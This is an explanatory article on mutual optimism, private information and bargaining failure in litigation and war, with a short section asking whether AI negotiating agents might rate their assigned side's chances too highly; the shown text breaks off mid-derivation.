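# Mutual optimism and bargaining failure between negotiating AI agents

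## What is mutual optimism, and how can it stop a deal that would benefit both sides?

Mutual optimism occurs when each side of a dispute rates its own prospects without a deal higher than the other side rates them. Economists use it to explain why parties who could settle cheaply sometimes go through expensive strikes, wars and lawsuits instead. The idea takes its most exact form in the economics of litigation, where two parties bargain over a sum of money, a court decides if they fail to agree, and going to court costs them both.

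Only about 5% of American legal cases go to trial, according to Vasserman and Yildiz (2018) in *Pretrial Negotiations Under Optimism*. Landes (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of the Courts*, reported a similar pattern in criminal justice. Of about 31,500 defendants in the US district courts in 1967, 13% stood trial and 73% pleaded guilty. Trials are therefore the exception that needs explaining. Legal costs can be large even when the two sides eventually settle. Princeton University, for example, spent more than $40 million on its defence against the Robertson family before they settled in 2008 (Yildiz 2010, *Bargaining with Optimism*).

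Suppose a small firm sues a former customer for $100,000. If the firm wins at trial, the customer pays the full amount, which is called the stake. If the firm loses, the customer pays nothing. A trial would cost each side $15,000 in legal fees, which neither gets back whatever the verdict.

A party's outside option is what it gets if the talks fail. Here both sides have the same one, the trial, though they may value it very differently. A party's reservation value, the worst terms it will accept, follows from its outside option. It is a minimum payment for the firm and a maximum payment for the customer. The settlement range (Yildiz and many other economists call it the contract zone) is the set of terms that both sides prefer to no deal. If the firm's minimum is above the customer's maximum, the range is empty. An impasse is a negotiation that ends without a deal, and it is wasteful when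 some deal could have left both sides better off.

Either party might also delegate the talks to an AI negotiator, a language model that makes and answers offers on behalf of a person, a firm or an assigned role. The arithmetic is the same whether a lawyer or a language model bargains.

### When the case settles and when it goes to trial

Landes was the first to work out the logic, in a 1971 essay on plea bargaining between a prosecutor and a defendant. In his analysis, the prosecutor has a limited budget and will offer a shorter sentence to save the resources a trial would use. If the two agree on the chance of conviction, a trial is a bad gamble for the defendant, who will refuse it unless he enjoys risk. Trials become more likely when the prosecutor rates the chance of conviction higher than the defendant does. An appendix extends the argument to civil suits. Landeo (2014), in *Law and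 Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, traces this account of trials to Landes, John Gould, Richard Posner and Steven Shavell.

The civil version takes a few lines. Let J be the stake, and let p be the plaintiff's estimate of the chance that the plaintiff wins. A trial is then worth pJ to the plaintiff on average, less its own trial costs, a. The plaintiff will accept nothing below

pJ − a.

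Let q be the defendant's estimate of the same chance, that is, the chance that the *plaintiff* wins. The defendant expects a trial to cost qJ on average plus its own trial costs, b, and will pay nothing above

qJ + b.

The settlement range is empty when the plaintiff's minimum exceeds the defendant's maximum. Rearranging gives the condition for a trial:

(p − q) × J > a + b.

The probability gap, p − q, is the plaintiff's estimate of the plaintiff's chance of winning minus the defendant's estimate of that same chance. The case goes to trial when the gap multiplied by the stake exceeds the two sides' combined trial costs.

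In the invented lawsuit, the joint costs are $30,000. Suppose the firm thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, and the customer thinks the firm's chance is 50%. The firm expects $70,000 from a verdict, less $15,000 in fees, so the least it will accept is $55,000. The customer expects to lose $50,000 plus its own $15,000 in fees, so the most it will pay is $65,000. Any payment between those figures suits both sides, so they can settle even though their estimates differ by 20 percentage points.

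Now suppose the customer thinks the firm has only a 30% chance of winning. The firm's minimum stays at $55,000, but the customer's maximum falls to $45,000. No payment satisfies both, so the case goes to trial and the two sides spend $30,000 on fees that a settlement would have saved.

The table adds two further pairs of estimates, which the discussion below takes up.

| Firm's estimate that the firm wins | Customer's estimate that the firm wins | Firm's minimum | Customer's maximum | Result |
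|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | $55,000 | $65,000 | Range of $10,000 |
| 70% | 30% | $55,000 | $45,000 | No range; trial |
| 80% | 80% | $65,000 | $95,000 | Range of $30,000 |
| 40% | 60% | $25,000 | $75,000 | Range of $50,000 |

Shavell (1981), in *Suit and Settlement vs. Trial*, made the same point with smaller numbers. The judgment is $10,000, and a trial costs the plaintiff $1,000 and the defendant $1,500. In each example, the defendant thinks the plaintiff has a 50% chance of winning, and so will pay up to $6,500 to settle. A plaintiff who agrees will accept anything above $4,000, and one who thinks the chance is 60% will accept anything above $5,000, so a settlement is possible in both cases. A plaintiff who thinks the chance is 80% wants at least $7,000, which is more than the defendant will pay, so the case goes to trial.

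Shavell's model makes strong simplifying assumptions. The parties care only about money and value $50,000 for certain the same as an even chance of $100,000. They settle whenever some sum is acceptable to both, and the talks cost nothing. The plaintiff must also be willing to go to trial if the talks fail. In the invented lawsuit, this means the firm must put its chance of winning at 15% or more, since otherwise the expected award would not cover its fees. Aversion to risk widens the settlement range by making a trial less attractive to both sides, while a taste for risk narrows it.

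### How costs and court rules change the threshold

Dividing the condition by the stake shows how far apart the two sides' estimates of the chance of winning can be before the case goes to trial. This threshold is the ratio of their joint costs to the stake. With joint costs of $30,000 and a stake of $100,000, it is 30 percentage points. If the stake rises to $1 million and the costs stay the same, a gap of just over 3 points is enough to send the case to trial. In practice, the parties would probably spend more on a bigger case, which would raise the threshold.

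Trials are therefore harder to avoid when they cost less. If fees fall to $5,000 a side while the estimates stay at 70% and 50%, the firm's minimum rises to $65,000 and the customer's maximum drops to $55,000, so no settlement is acceptable to both. Landes found some evidence of this in the US district courts, where subsidies for defendants' legal fees were associated with more trials.

The threshold also depends on who pays the legal costs. The calculation so far follows the American rule, under which each side pays its own. Under the English rule the loser pays for both, so a party that is confident of winning also expects to pay no fees. In the invented lawsuit, this adds $30,000 in fees to the $100,000 stake, so the winner's prize is in effect $130,000. The threshold falls from 30 percentage points to 30/130, or about 23. Shavell showed that when the parties agree on the size of the award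 and differ only about the chance of winning, the English rule makes a trial more likely once the plaintiff has sued.

All-or-nothing verdicts have a similar effect. Yildiz describes work by James Andreoni and Ray Madoff that compares them with awards a judge can scale to the strength of the case. Suppose the firm is sure the judge will find its case 60% convincing, and the customer is sure the judge will find the firm's case only 40% convincing. If the award is proportional, the firm expects to receive $60,000 and the customer expects the firm to receive $40,000. That $20,000 difference is less than their $30,000 in joint costs, so they can still settle. If the judge must give everything to whichever side is ahead, each side is certain it will win, and a 20-point disagreement about the evidence becomes a 100-point gap between their estimates of the firm's chance of winning.

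### In what sense the trial is a waste

An impasse may not seem wasteful when both parties chose it knowingly. In the 70% and 30% case, each side rejects every offer the other would be willing to make, and by its own estimates it is right to. Yildiz points out that in this simple model a trial happens only when it is the best plan available *given what the two parties believe*. They are in effect betting with each other. Some litigants make the bet explicit by agreeing in advance on a high payment if the plaintiff wins and a low one if it loses, then going to trial. Yildiz cites an analysis by Prescott, Spier and Yoon in which such contracts make sense for parties who are risk-averse but optimistic.

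The firm and the customer cannot both be right about the odds. The firm expects to gain $55,000 and the customer expects to lose $45,000, so together they expect a gain of $10,000 from a procedure that is certain to cost them $30,000. The $40,000 difference equals the gap between their probability estimates multiplied by the stake.

An outsider can see the loss without knowing the true odds. For any single probability applied to both sides, a payment equal to that probability times $100,000 leaves each of them $15,000 better off on average than a trial. Both would also have done better without a trial whatever the verdict: if the firm wins, with a payment of $100,000 and no lawyers, and if it loses, with the firm dropping the case. Mutual optimism can stop a deal that would benefit both sides because each side judges the deal by its own forecast and so does not see the benefit.

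### Why a shared mistake does no harm to the settlement

Whether the two sides go to trial depends on how far apart their estimates are, not on how accurate they are. Suppose the firm's real chance of winning is 20%, but both sides have misread the law and put it at 80%. Their settlement range runs from $65,000 to $95,000, as wide as it would be if both had judged the case correctly. They settle, and the customer unjustly pays far too much, but no money is spent on a trial. Gans (2024), in *Demand for Artificial Intelligence in Settlement Negotiations*, starts from a model in which the parties hold the same beliefs about the trial. In that model they always settle, because the verdict only moves money between them, while the trial costs are a pure loss. Economists often build in shared beliefs by assuming a common prior, meaning that the parties would hold the same beliefs if they had the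 same information.

Pessimism doesn't prevent a settlement either, and even makes one easier to reach. If the firm gives itself a 40% chance and the customer gives the firm 60%, the range stretches from $25,000 to $75,000.

This is why the quality of one side's forecasts is a poor guide to whether negotiations will fail. The usual measure is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, the events it calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Vasserman and Yildiz cite a survey by Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues that asked American lawyers with a case awaiting trial how likely they were to achieve a minimum goal they had set for it. Lawyers with ten or more years of experience gave an average of 63%, and 55% of them achieved the goal.

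Whether an error of that size matters depends on the other side's error. If lawyers for both parties overrated their own case by 8 points, the probability gap would be 16 points. That is too small to stop a settlement in the invented lawsuit, but it would be enough wherever joint trial costs come to less than 16% of the stake. (The comparison is rough, since a lawyer's minimum goal need not be outright victory.) If both lawyers erred by 8 points in the plaintiff's favour, the gap would be zero. So errors threaten a deal when they depend on which side a party is on. Self-serving bias, the tendency to judge what is fair or likely in a way that favours one's own side, produces such errors.

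A gap between the two sides' probability estimates also doesn't prove that either side has reasoned badly. One side may have private information, meaning facts relevant to the bargain that the other side lacks. Theorists have used this possibility to develop a competing explanation of impasse.

### Optimism about the court and optimism about the counterpart

Besides being too optimistic about the outside option, which here is what the court will award, a negotiator can be too optimistic about the other side.

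The earlier estimates of 70% and 50% leave a range from $55,000 to $65,000. Shavell assumes that the parties will settle somewhere in that range, at a figure that depends on bargaining power and skill. Gans assumes that they will split the difference and settle at $60,000. But if the firm is convinced that the customer will give way and pay close to $65,000, while the customer is convinced that the firm will come down to nearly $55,000, each will hold out for the better price. They may settle late, after spending money on the wait, or run out of time and end up before a judge, even though a deal was available from the start by their own estimates of the verdict.

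In Yildiz's basic model, two players divide a dollar that shrinks with every round of delay, and chance decides who makes the next offer. Making the offer is valuable because the player who makes it can keep what is saved by agreeing immediately. If each player thinks it has a 60% chance of making the next offer, the two chances add up to 120%, and the extra 20 percentage points measure their optimism about bargaining power. Yildiz warns that the simple condition for a trial may mislead here, since it applies to beliefs about a court's final decision, not beliefs about how the bargaining will go. Vasserman and Yildiz make the same distinction in their model of lawsuits, which centers on optimism about the judge.

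A trustworthy forecast of the verdict would close the gap between the two parties' probability estimates, but it would do little for parties who agree about the court and are each waiting for the other to concede. An experiment that gives each bargainer a fixed reservation value ("do not accept less than $55,000") cannot show the effect of optimism about the outside option, because the bargainer has no outside option to misjudge. Any impasse must have another cause, such as overconfidence about the counterpart or poor bargaining.

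### Why the question arises for AI agents

Better reasoning may not prevent such failures when people and firms delegate negotiations to AI agents. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent uncertain about its counterpart faces a trade-off, because a more ambitious demand brings a larger gain if accepted but is more likely to be refused. The agent may be uncertain about how much the counterpart values a deal, what its outside option is or what it believes about others. Sometimes the agents' demands are incompatible and the bargain fails. Since the cause is the agents' incentives and not a lack of ability, Hammond and colleagues conclude that general advances in AI "may not solve such problems by default".

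That argument concerns private information. It applies only partly to mutual optimism, because two parties can also overrate their prospects through simple misjudgement, which greater ability might cure. Hammond and colleagues make a similar point in a footnote about military conflict in the same survey. They write that AI systems, if robust enough, could be less prone than people to the errors of judgement that make conflicts worse, partly because the systems could give calibrated estimates of their own uncertainty.

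Hammond and colleagues observe that AI agents may often deal with similar agents, such as ones based on the same chatbot. Two copies of a model that read the same case file might well make the same mistakes about it, and shared mistakes leave the settlement range intact. The danger is that a model's estimate may depend on which side it represents. If a model rates the firm's chances at 70% when it acts for the firm and at 30% when it acts for the customer, two copies of it will go to trial over a case that a single copy, asked as a neutral party, could have valued for both sides.

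Finding out whether language models behave like this takes more than one kind of experiment. A model's estimates may favour its assigned side by too little to eliminate the settlement range, and AI negotiators may walk away from available deals for reasons other than inflated estimates. Testing whether inflated estimates cause these failures requires an experiment that changes the estimates, holds the rest of the bargain fixed and counts how many deals are still reached.

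## Do cases go to trial because of optimism or because of hidden information?

A party can refuse a reasonable settlement without overrating its case, either because it knows something the other side does not or because it holds out for more when it cannot tell how strong the other side's position is. Models built on mutual optimism dominated the economics of litigation until the mid-1980s, as Lee and Klerman (2016) recount in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*, and models built on private information have been more common since. The difference matters because exchanging evidence removes private information but may do little to help two parties settle if they read the same evidence differently.

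### An offer that only some opponents accept

The legal scholar Lucian Bebchuk published the standard model of private information in 1984. As Landeo describes it, the defendant knows the plaintiff's chance of winning, while the plaintiff knows only how that chance varies from one defendant to another. The plaintiff names a sum, and the defendant either pays it or goes to trial. Economists call this a screening model because the demand separates defendants who accept from those who refuse.

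*The Reduced Form of Litigation Models and the Plaintiff's Win Rate* (Gelbach, 2016) describes a simpler version by Shavell with only two kinds of defendant. This version fits the invented lawsuit, where the stake is $100,000 and a trial costs each side $15,000. Suppose half of the customers in such disputes have a document that damages the firm's claim. The firm has a 20% chance of beating a customer with the document and a 70% chance against one without it. Each customer knows whether it has the document, but the firm does not.

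A customer with the document will pay up to $35,000, which is the $20,000 it expects to lose at trial plus its fees. A customer without the document will pay up to $85,000. The firm's two sensible demands are therefore $35,000 and $85,000.

| Firm's demand | Customer with the document | Customer without it | Firm's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $35,000 | Pays $35,000 | Pays $35,000 | $35,000 |
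| $85,000 | Goes to trial; firm nets $5,000 on average | Pays $85,000 | $45,000 |

The firm demands $85,000, and half of the cases go to trial, each at a joint cost of $30,000. Neither side has misjudged the odds. Before the talks, the firm puts its chance of winning at 45%, which is correct on average, and the customer with the document correctly puts the firm's chance at 20%. This 25-point gap is less than the 30 points needed to eliminate the settlement range, so by their own estimates both would gain from settling for any amount between $30,000 and $35,000. The firm still demands $85,000 because that earns it more across all the customers it might be facing.

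This result depends on the firm making only one demand. A refusal reveals that the customer has the document, and the firm would then accept $35,000. But if customers expected a second, lower demand, those without the document would refuse the first one too.

It also depends on how common the document is. Let φ be the share of customers who have it, and let L and H be the firm's chances against customers with and without it. The high demand pays when

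(1 − φ) × (H − L) × J > φ × (a + b).

The left side is the extra money the firm collects from customers without the document, and the right side is the joint cost of going to trial against customers who have it. In the example, the condition holds until 62.5% of customers have the document. Above that share, the firm asks for $35,000 and every case settles.

In Bebchuk's own model, the plaintiff's chance of winning can take any value in a range. A slightly higher demand brings in more from every defendant who still accepts, but also sends a few more to trial. If the firm's chance were equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100%, its best demand would be $85,000, and 70% of customers would refuse it. If the range were only 30% to 70%, the best demand would be $55,000, and a quarter would refuse. Landeo lists the general predictions: trials become more frequent when the stake rises, when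 trial costs fall and when the uninformed side is more uncertain.

Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde reversed the roles in 1986, letting the informed party make the offer. A customer with a strong defence can then signal this with a low offer. Customers with weak defences would copy that offer if the firm always accepted it, so the firm has to refuse low offers often enough to make bluffing unprofitable. Gelbach gives a formula for this kind of model. With the costs of the invented lawsuit, it implies that a customer who is certain to lose always settles, one with a 70% chance of losing goes to trial 63% of the time, and one with a 20% chance of losing does so 93% of the time.

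### When no bargaining procedure can settle every case

In the first example, a mediator could have settled every case by proposing that each customer pay $33,000, which would have left the firm and both kinds of customer better off than a trial. In some disputes, no mediator could do this. Suppose the firm has a 10% chance of winning against customers with the document and a 90% chance against the rest, with half of customers in each group. A customer with the document will pay at most $25,000. The firm, whose average chance of winning is 50%, wants at least $35,000. Any procedure that settled every case would have to charge all customers the same amount, since otherwise customers facing the higher charge would pose as the other kind. No single payment is acceptable to everyone, so some cases must go to trial however the parties negotiate.

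Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a more general result about trade in 1983. A seller owns an object that a buyer may want. Each knows only its own valuation, the two valuations are statistically independent, and their possible ranges overlap, so neither side can be sure that a worthwhile trade exists. Both act in their own interest and can walk away, and no outsider contributes money. Under these conditions, no procedure can bring about every trade that would benefit both sides. The buyer gains by understating its valuation and the seller by overstating its own, and the payments needed to make both honest would exceed the gains from trade. If both valuations are equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $100, even the best procedure misses the trades that would yield a joint gain of less than $25.

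The theorem does not imply that most negotiations fail, and it does not apply when both sides already know of a price they would both accept whatever their private valuations. Lawsuits fit its assumption of independent valuations poorly, because two litigants who study the same events will usually form related estimates. Lee and Klerman cite McAfee and Reny's 1992 result that full efficiency is possible in principle when valuations are correlated, though it may require a third party who breaks even only on average.

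Efficiency here means reaching every deal that both sides prefer by their own estimates. Myerson and Satterthwaite explain why parties may fail to reach such a deal even when a settlement range exists. Mutual optimism can eliminate that range, and then even a perfect bargaining procedure will not produce a settlement.

### Honest errors and the cases that reach court

Two sides can both become optimistic by chance. In 1984, George Priest and Benjamin Klein published a model in which each party estimates the strength of the case with an error that averages zero. As Klerman and Lee (2025) explain in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, the model places every dispute on a line according to how far the defendant's conduct departed from the legal standard. The plaintiff wins every case on one side of the standard and loses the rest. The parties know the standard but not exactly where their own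 case lies.

Sometimes the plaintiff errs in its own favour while the defendant errs in the opposite direction, and a probability gap opens. Just as often the errors make both sides pessimistic, and they settle. No one has a self-serving bias, but the cases that go to trial are the ones in which chance made both sides hopeful. (Lee and Klerman note that the differing estimates can stand either for private clues about the case or for different starting beliefs.)

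Klerman, Lee and Liu (2018), in *Litigation and Selection with Correlated Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, give the example of a road accident where the speed limit is 30 miles per hour and each side may misjudge the driver's speed by 5. If the true speed was 50, the estimates might be 45 and 55, and both sides would agree that the driver was speeding. If the true speed was 30, the plaintiff might estimate 35 and the driver 25, and each would expect to win.

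Klerman and Lee calculate the size of this effect. Suppose the plaintiff thinks the case lies exactly on the legal standard, and the defendant's estimate is one standard deviation of the error more favourable to the defence. The plaintiff then puts its chance of winning at 50% and the defendant puts it at 16%, a gap of 34 points. If the plaintiff's estimate is instead two standard deviations on the losing side and the defendant's is one further, they put the chance at about 2.2% and 0.1%. They disagree just as much about the facts, but their probabilities differ by only about 2 points. With the 30-point threshold of the invented lawsuit, the first pair would go to trial and the second would settle.

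Tried cases are therefore a selected sample of disputes, as nearly all later models also conclude. Klerman tested this on private criminal prosecutions from the thirteenth century. For a time, English judges took jury verdicts even in cases that the parties had settled, and the proportion of defendants found guilty differed by 45 percentage points between settled and litigated cases. However, Helland, Klerman and Lee found almost no selection in New York contingent-fee cases, where the average settlement nearly equaled the average value of going to trial.

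### Why plaintiffs might win half of all trials

Priest and Klein also predicted that, under certain conditions, plaintiffs will win about 50% of trials, regardless of the law or the mix of disputes. This prediction became better known than the model.

The argument relies on symmetry. Let d be a case's distance from the legal standard, measured in units of the parties' typical error and positive on the plaintiff's side, and let t(d) be the chance that the case goes to trial. If both sides have equal stakes and are equally prone to error, then t(d) = t(−d), so a case slightly in the plaintiff's favour is as likely to go to trial as one equally far in the defendant's favour. As the errors shrink, the cases that reach trial fall within an ever narrower band around the standard, where there are about as many disputes on one side as on the other, so the share of trials that plaintiffs win approaches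 half.

The result does not depend on the overall mix of disputes. If plaintiffs deserved to win 8,000 of 10,000 disputes, but only the 100 closest to the standard went to trial, plaintiffs would still win about 50 of those. Lee and Klerman gave the first rigorous proof of this under Priest and Klein's own set-up, more than 30 years after the original article.

The proof concerns a limit, and real litigation may be far from it. Judges dispose of many cases without a trial, so Priest and Klein were wrong to infer from an American trial rate of 1% that 99% of cases settled. Klerman and Lee put the American settlement rate at about two-thirds and say it is often 20% or lower elsewhere. If settlement rates are this low, the parties' errors must be larger than Priest and Klein assumed, and the mix of disputes can affect who wins.

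Unequal stakes also break the symmetry. Suppose losing in court would cost the customer a further $50,000 in damaged reputation, which a settlement would avoid. If the firm puts its chance of winning at 90% and the customer puts it at 50%, the firm wants at least $75,000 and the customer will pay up to $90,000, so they settle. If the estimates are 50% and 10%, the firm wants at least $35,000 but the customer will pay only $30,000, so they go to trial. The estimates differ by 40 points in both cases, but the reputational loss leads the two sides to settle the firm's stronger case, which pushes the plaintiffs' win rate at trial below 50%.

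Bargaining power also affects who wins at trial. Priest and Klein did not specify how the parties negotiate. Klerman and colleagues added a single take-it-or-leave-it offer to their model. Close cases were still the most likely to go to trial, but the win rate favoured whoever made the offer, because that party could settle nearly all the cases it was likely to lose.

### Trials between parties who agree about the odds

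Two parties with the same information and the same estimate may still go to trial if one of them likes the gamble. *Glass half full?* (Research Features, 2024) summarises a model that Keith Hylton built on this idea. The model draws on prospect theory, which holds that people tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose. A plaintiff chooses between a certain gain and an uncertain one, but a defendant loses money whether it settles or fights, so it may prefer to take its chances in court.

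If the firm and the customer both put the firm's chance at 50%, the firm will accept $35,000, and a customer who is indifferent to risk will pay up to $65,000. The case will go to trial only if the customer has a strong taste for risk, worth more than the $30,000 in joint costs. In some versions of Hylton's model, plaintiffs also win exactly half of trials, so a 50% win rate doesn't by itself show that trials result from the honest errors in Priest and Klein's model.

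### What changes when the loser pays

The English rule, under which the loser pays both sides' costs, lowers the threshold for a trial. The exact condition follows from the two reservation values. Let C stand for the joint costs, a + b. The plaintiff receives J if it wins and pays C if it loses, so it will accept nothing below

pJ − (1 − p)C.

The defendant pays J + C if it loses and nothing if it wins, so it will pay nothing above

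q(J + C).

The plaintiff's minimum exceeds the defendant's maximum, and the case goes to trial, when

(p − q) × (J + C) > C.

Suppose the firm thinks it has a 75% chance of winning, and the customer thinks the firm's chance is 50%. Under the American rule, the firm will accept as little as $60,000 and the customer will pay up to $65,000, so they can settle. Under the English rule, the firm's minimum rises to $67,500 while the customer's maximum stays at $65,000, so the case goes to trial.

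Shavell identifies an exception. The defendant may think the plaintiff is more likely to win than the plaintiff does, while the plaintiff expects a much larger award than the defendant does. These two might go to trial under the American rule but settle under the English one.

The English rule also affects which disputes become lawsuits. The firm needs about a 23% chance of winning for a trial to be worthwhile, compared with 15% under the American rule. The English rule therefore discourages weak claims but makes the remaining ones harder to settle, so it could increase or reduce the total number of trials.

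Katz (1998), in *Indemnity of Legal Fees*, explains that the English rule encourages parties to spend more on a trial, because it raises the stakes and each side expects that the other may end up paying its fees. A plaintiff who is 90% sure of winning expects an extra dollar of fees to cost only 10 cents, so confident parties increase their spending the most. Katz also points out that real courts usually shift only part of the costs. If the loser paid half of the winner's fees, the threshold in the invented lawsuit would be about 26 points, compared with 30 under the American rule and 23 under the English rule.

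Depoorter and De Mot (2022), in *Optimism & Expenditures*, show that optimism may widen the settlement range if it leads the parties to plan to spend more on litigation. The invented lawsuit goes to trial under the American rule when the estimates are 70% and 30% and fees are $15,000 a side. If the same optimism led each side to budget $22,000, the firm would accept $48,000 and the customer would pay up to $52,000, so they could settle.

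### What trial records can reveal

The rival explanations make different predictions about which cases go to trial and what would prevent it.

| Cause of trial | Cases most likely to be tried | Plaintiffs' win rate at trial | Effect of sharing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased errors | Close ones | Near 50% if errors are small and stakes equal | Brings estimates together |
| Private information | Those that favour the informed side | Low if defendants are informed, high if plaintiffs are | Removes the cause |
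| Self-serving bias | Those with ambiguous facts | No fixed figure | May do little |
| Taste for risk | Those with a risk-seeking party | Exactly 50% in some versions | Leaves the taste for risk intact |

Trial costs are less useful for telling the explanations apart, because higher costs should make trials rarer under both. They widen the settlement range between optimists, and they make it more expensive for Bebchuk's plaintiff to risk a refusal. Friedman and Wittman (2003) find the same effect in *Litigation with Symmetric Bargaining and Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, where each side has some private information.

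Win rates look more promising for telling the two explanations apart. In the two-type example, the firm would win 45% of disputes if all of them went to trial, but it wins only 20% of those that do, because only customers with the document refuse its demand. Waldfogel (1998), in *Reconciling Asymmetric Information and Divergent Expectations Theories of Litigation*, based a test on this difference. As trials become rarer, the plaintiffs' win rate should move towards 50% if honest errors cause trials, and towards 0 or 100% if informed parties go to court only when they expect to win.

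The data fitted the first pattern. Waldfogel also found signs of private information in the cases that judges decided before trial, since one side won most of them. The two findings are compatible if early rulings and settlements remove the likely winners and the likely losers, leaving the closer cases for trial. Chang and Hubbard, who studied about half a million observations from Taiwan, also reported "strongly suggestive evidence" for Priest and Klein's model.

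Even so, a win rate near 50% is weak evidence about what caused the trials. In Friedman and Wittman's model, plaintiffs win half of trials whether costs are high or low. Close cases go to trial when costs are high, while extreme cases do when costs are low, and the near-certain wins then offset the near-certain losses.

A lopsided win rate is also hard to interpret. Studdert and Mello asked experts to review the files of medical malpractice claims and found that 10% of claims involving a medical error went to trial, compared with 23% of the others. Doctors may have known better than patients whether they had made a mistake, and gone to trial when they hadn't. Or doctors may have had more to lose, since a verdict against them would harm their reputation. Klerman and Lee note that both explanations predict few wins for patients.

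Gelbach shows that the difficulty is general. If stakes and costs can vary freely from case to case, a version of Priest and Klein's model can produce the same trials and win rates as any rival model that specifies the parties' beliefs, which cases they litigate and how often plaintiffs win.

In the two-type example, the firm and the customer with the document go to trial with a probability gap of only 25 points, although the simple optimism condition requires more than 30. But if settlement talks cost the two sides $6,000 in total, settling would save only $24,000, the threshold would fall to 24 points, and optimism would explain the trial equally well. The customers without the document would still settle, since they rate the firm's chances higher than the firm does. An outsider who did not know the cost of the talks could not tell whether optimism or hidden information caused the trial.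 Gelbach finds that even good data on stakes and costs would seldom rule out the optimism condition when trials are rare.

Court records include verdicts but rarely what each side knew and believed when it turned down the last offer. To distinguish optimism from hidden information, a researcher needs to record what each side expects before the verdict and control what information each side has.

### When bias and private information combine

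Real disputes may involve both optimism and hidden information, and together they can prevent a settlement that neither would prevent alone. Suppose that 65% of customers have the damaging document. The firm's best demand is then $35,000, and every case settles. Now suppose each customer also underestimates the firm's chance of winning by 10 points. If the firm could see the document, this bias would not prevent settlement, because a 10-point gap is far below the threshold. But if the firm cannot see it, customers with the document will pay no more than $25,000. A firm unaware of the bias still demands $35,000, while a firm that knows about it does better by demanding $75,000 from everyone. Customers with the document refuse either demand, so 65% of cases go to trial.

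Farmer and Pecorino added self-serving bias to Bebchuk's model in 2002. As Landeo reports, they found that bias commits the party receiving an offer to a tougher position, which makes an impasse more likely.

*Playing against an Apparent Opponent* (Landeo, Nikitin and Izmalkov, 2012) starts from Reinganum and Wilde's model instead. Only the plaintiff knows its financial losses, and both sides have biased views of what a court will award for harms such as pain and suffering. Neither side is aware of its own bias or the other's, so each plans its strategy on the mistaken assumption that the other shares its beliefs.

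Bias on either side makes disputes more likely in this model. A biased plaintiff also gets a lower payoff, because its bias reduces the advantage of making the first offer. The defendant's bias also leads to more accidents, because a potential defendant who expects to lose less in court spends less on preventing them.

Landeo and colleagues also question a common legal reform, a cap on damages for pain and suffering. In their model, a cap can increase disputes if it seems low to the defendant and high to the plaintiff, each judging it against a biased estimate of the award. Supporters expect a cap to reduce disputes by limiting what the parties can fight over.

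## Can both sides stay optimistic while they bargain?

The main theoretical objection to mutual optimism is that bargaining should reduce it. A plaintiff who turns down a good offer reveals something about how it sees the case. If the parties share a common prior and disagree only because they have seen different evidence, each should treat the other's confidence as a sign of evidence it has not seen. Their estimates should then converge as they bargain, until the gap no longer blocks a settlement.

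### Why rational parties should not agree to disagree

The game theorist Robert Aumann made this objection precise in 1976. He proved that if two people have a common prior and their estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal, even if they are based on different evidence. The estimates are common knowledge when each person knows both, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

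Suppose the invented lawsuit depends on two witnesses, each equally likely to support either side. The firm has interviewed one and the customer has interviewed the other. The firm is certain to win if both witnesses support it, is certain to lose if both support the customer, and has a 50% chance of winning if they split.

The firm's witness supports the firm, so the firm puts its chance of winning at 75%. The customer's witness supports the customer, so the customer puts the firm's chance at 25%. The 50-point gap is well above the 30 points needed to send this case to trial. But if both sides honestly announce their estimates, each can work out that the other has a helpful witness. Both then know that the witnesses are split and revise the firm's chance to 50%, so any payment between $35,000 and $65,000 is acceptable to both.

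An offer can have a similar effect. If the customer offers $40,000, the most it would pay at its first estimate, a firm with an unhelpful witness should accept, since its minimum is only $10,000. A refusal therefore suggests that the witness is helpful, so the customer should raise its estimate to 50% and its maximum to $65,000, which is above the firm's minimum of $60,000.

The weak point is the assumption that both sides are honest. A firm with an unhelpful witness would also like the customer to believe that its chance is 75%, and it might refuse $40,000 in the hope of getting more. Aumann's theorem applies once the estimates are common knowledge, but bargainers often have reasons to hide them.

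### The argument over war

Political scientists have debated the same problem because mutual optimism is one of the best-known explanations of war. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, shows that the arithmetic is the same as in a lawsuit. If two states are dividing $100, and each is certain it would win all of it in a war that would cost it $20, neither will accept less than $80.

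Fearon then asks how rational leaders could disagree so badly. Blainey blamed national moods and wishful thinking. Military analysts might also reach different conclusions because war is complicated. Fearon considers neither explanation fully rational, since he follows the economist John Harsanyi in holding that rational people with the same information should have the same beliefs. That leaves private information as the source of disagreement, but leaders who know that the other side has secrets should distrust their own estimates, and both states could gain by pooling what they know.

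Fearon answers that states have incentives to misrepresent what they know. If a threat to fight reliably won concessions, weak states would make it as readily as strong ones, and their opponents would learn nothing from it. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders expected Russia to bluster and largely ignored the warning.

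States also conceal their strengths. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50% if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew more about its own army's recent reforms. Sharing this knowledge might have made Russia more willing to compromise, but a state that reveals its capabilities and plans may fight at a disadvantage.

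*Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay, 2007) takes the objection further with a game in which Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the player with the higher number wins a point from the other, and both pay a small fee. If either declines, nobody wins or pays anything.

Alice might think that a 4 is good enough to play, because it beats more numbers than it loses to. But Bob will reason in the same way and play only with a 4 or more, so her 4 can at best tie. Once both see this, neither plays with a 4. Then a 5 can at best tie too, since the opponent must have at least a 5. That leaves only players with a 6, who are sure to tie and lose the fee, so nobody plays, whatever they roll.

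Fey and Ramsay prove a general version for war. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two states' chances of winning, r₁ and r₂ the shares they would get from a settlement, and c₁ and c₂ their costs of fighting, each averaged over all the circumstances in which they go to war. The prize is worth 1. Each state fights only if war is at least as good as the settlement:

p₁ − c₁ ≥ r₁ and p₂ − c₂ ≥ r₂.

Adding these gives

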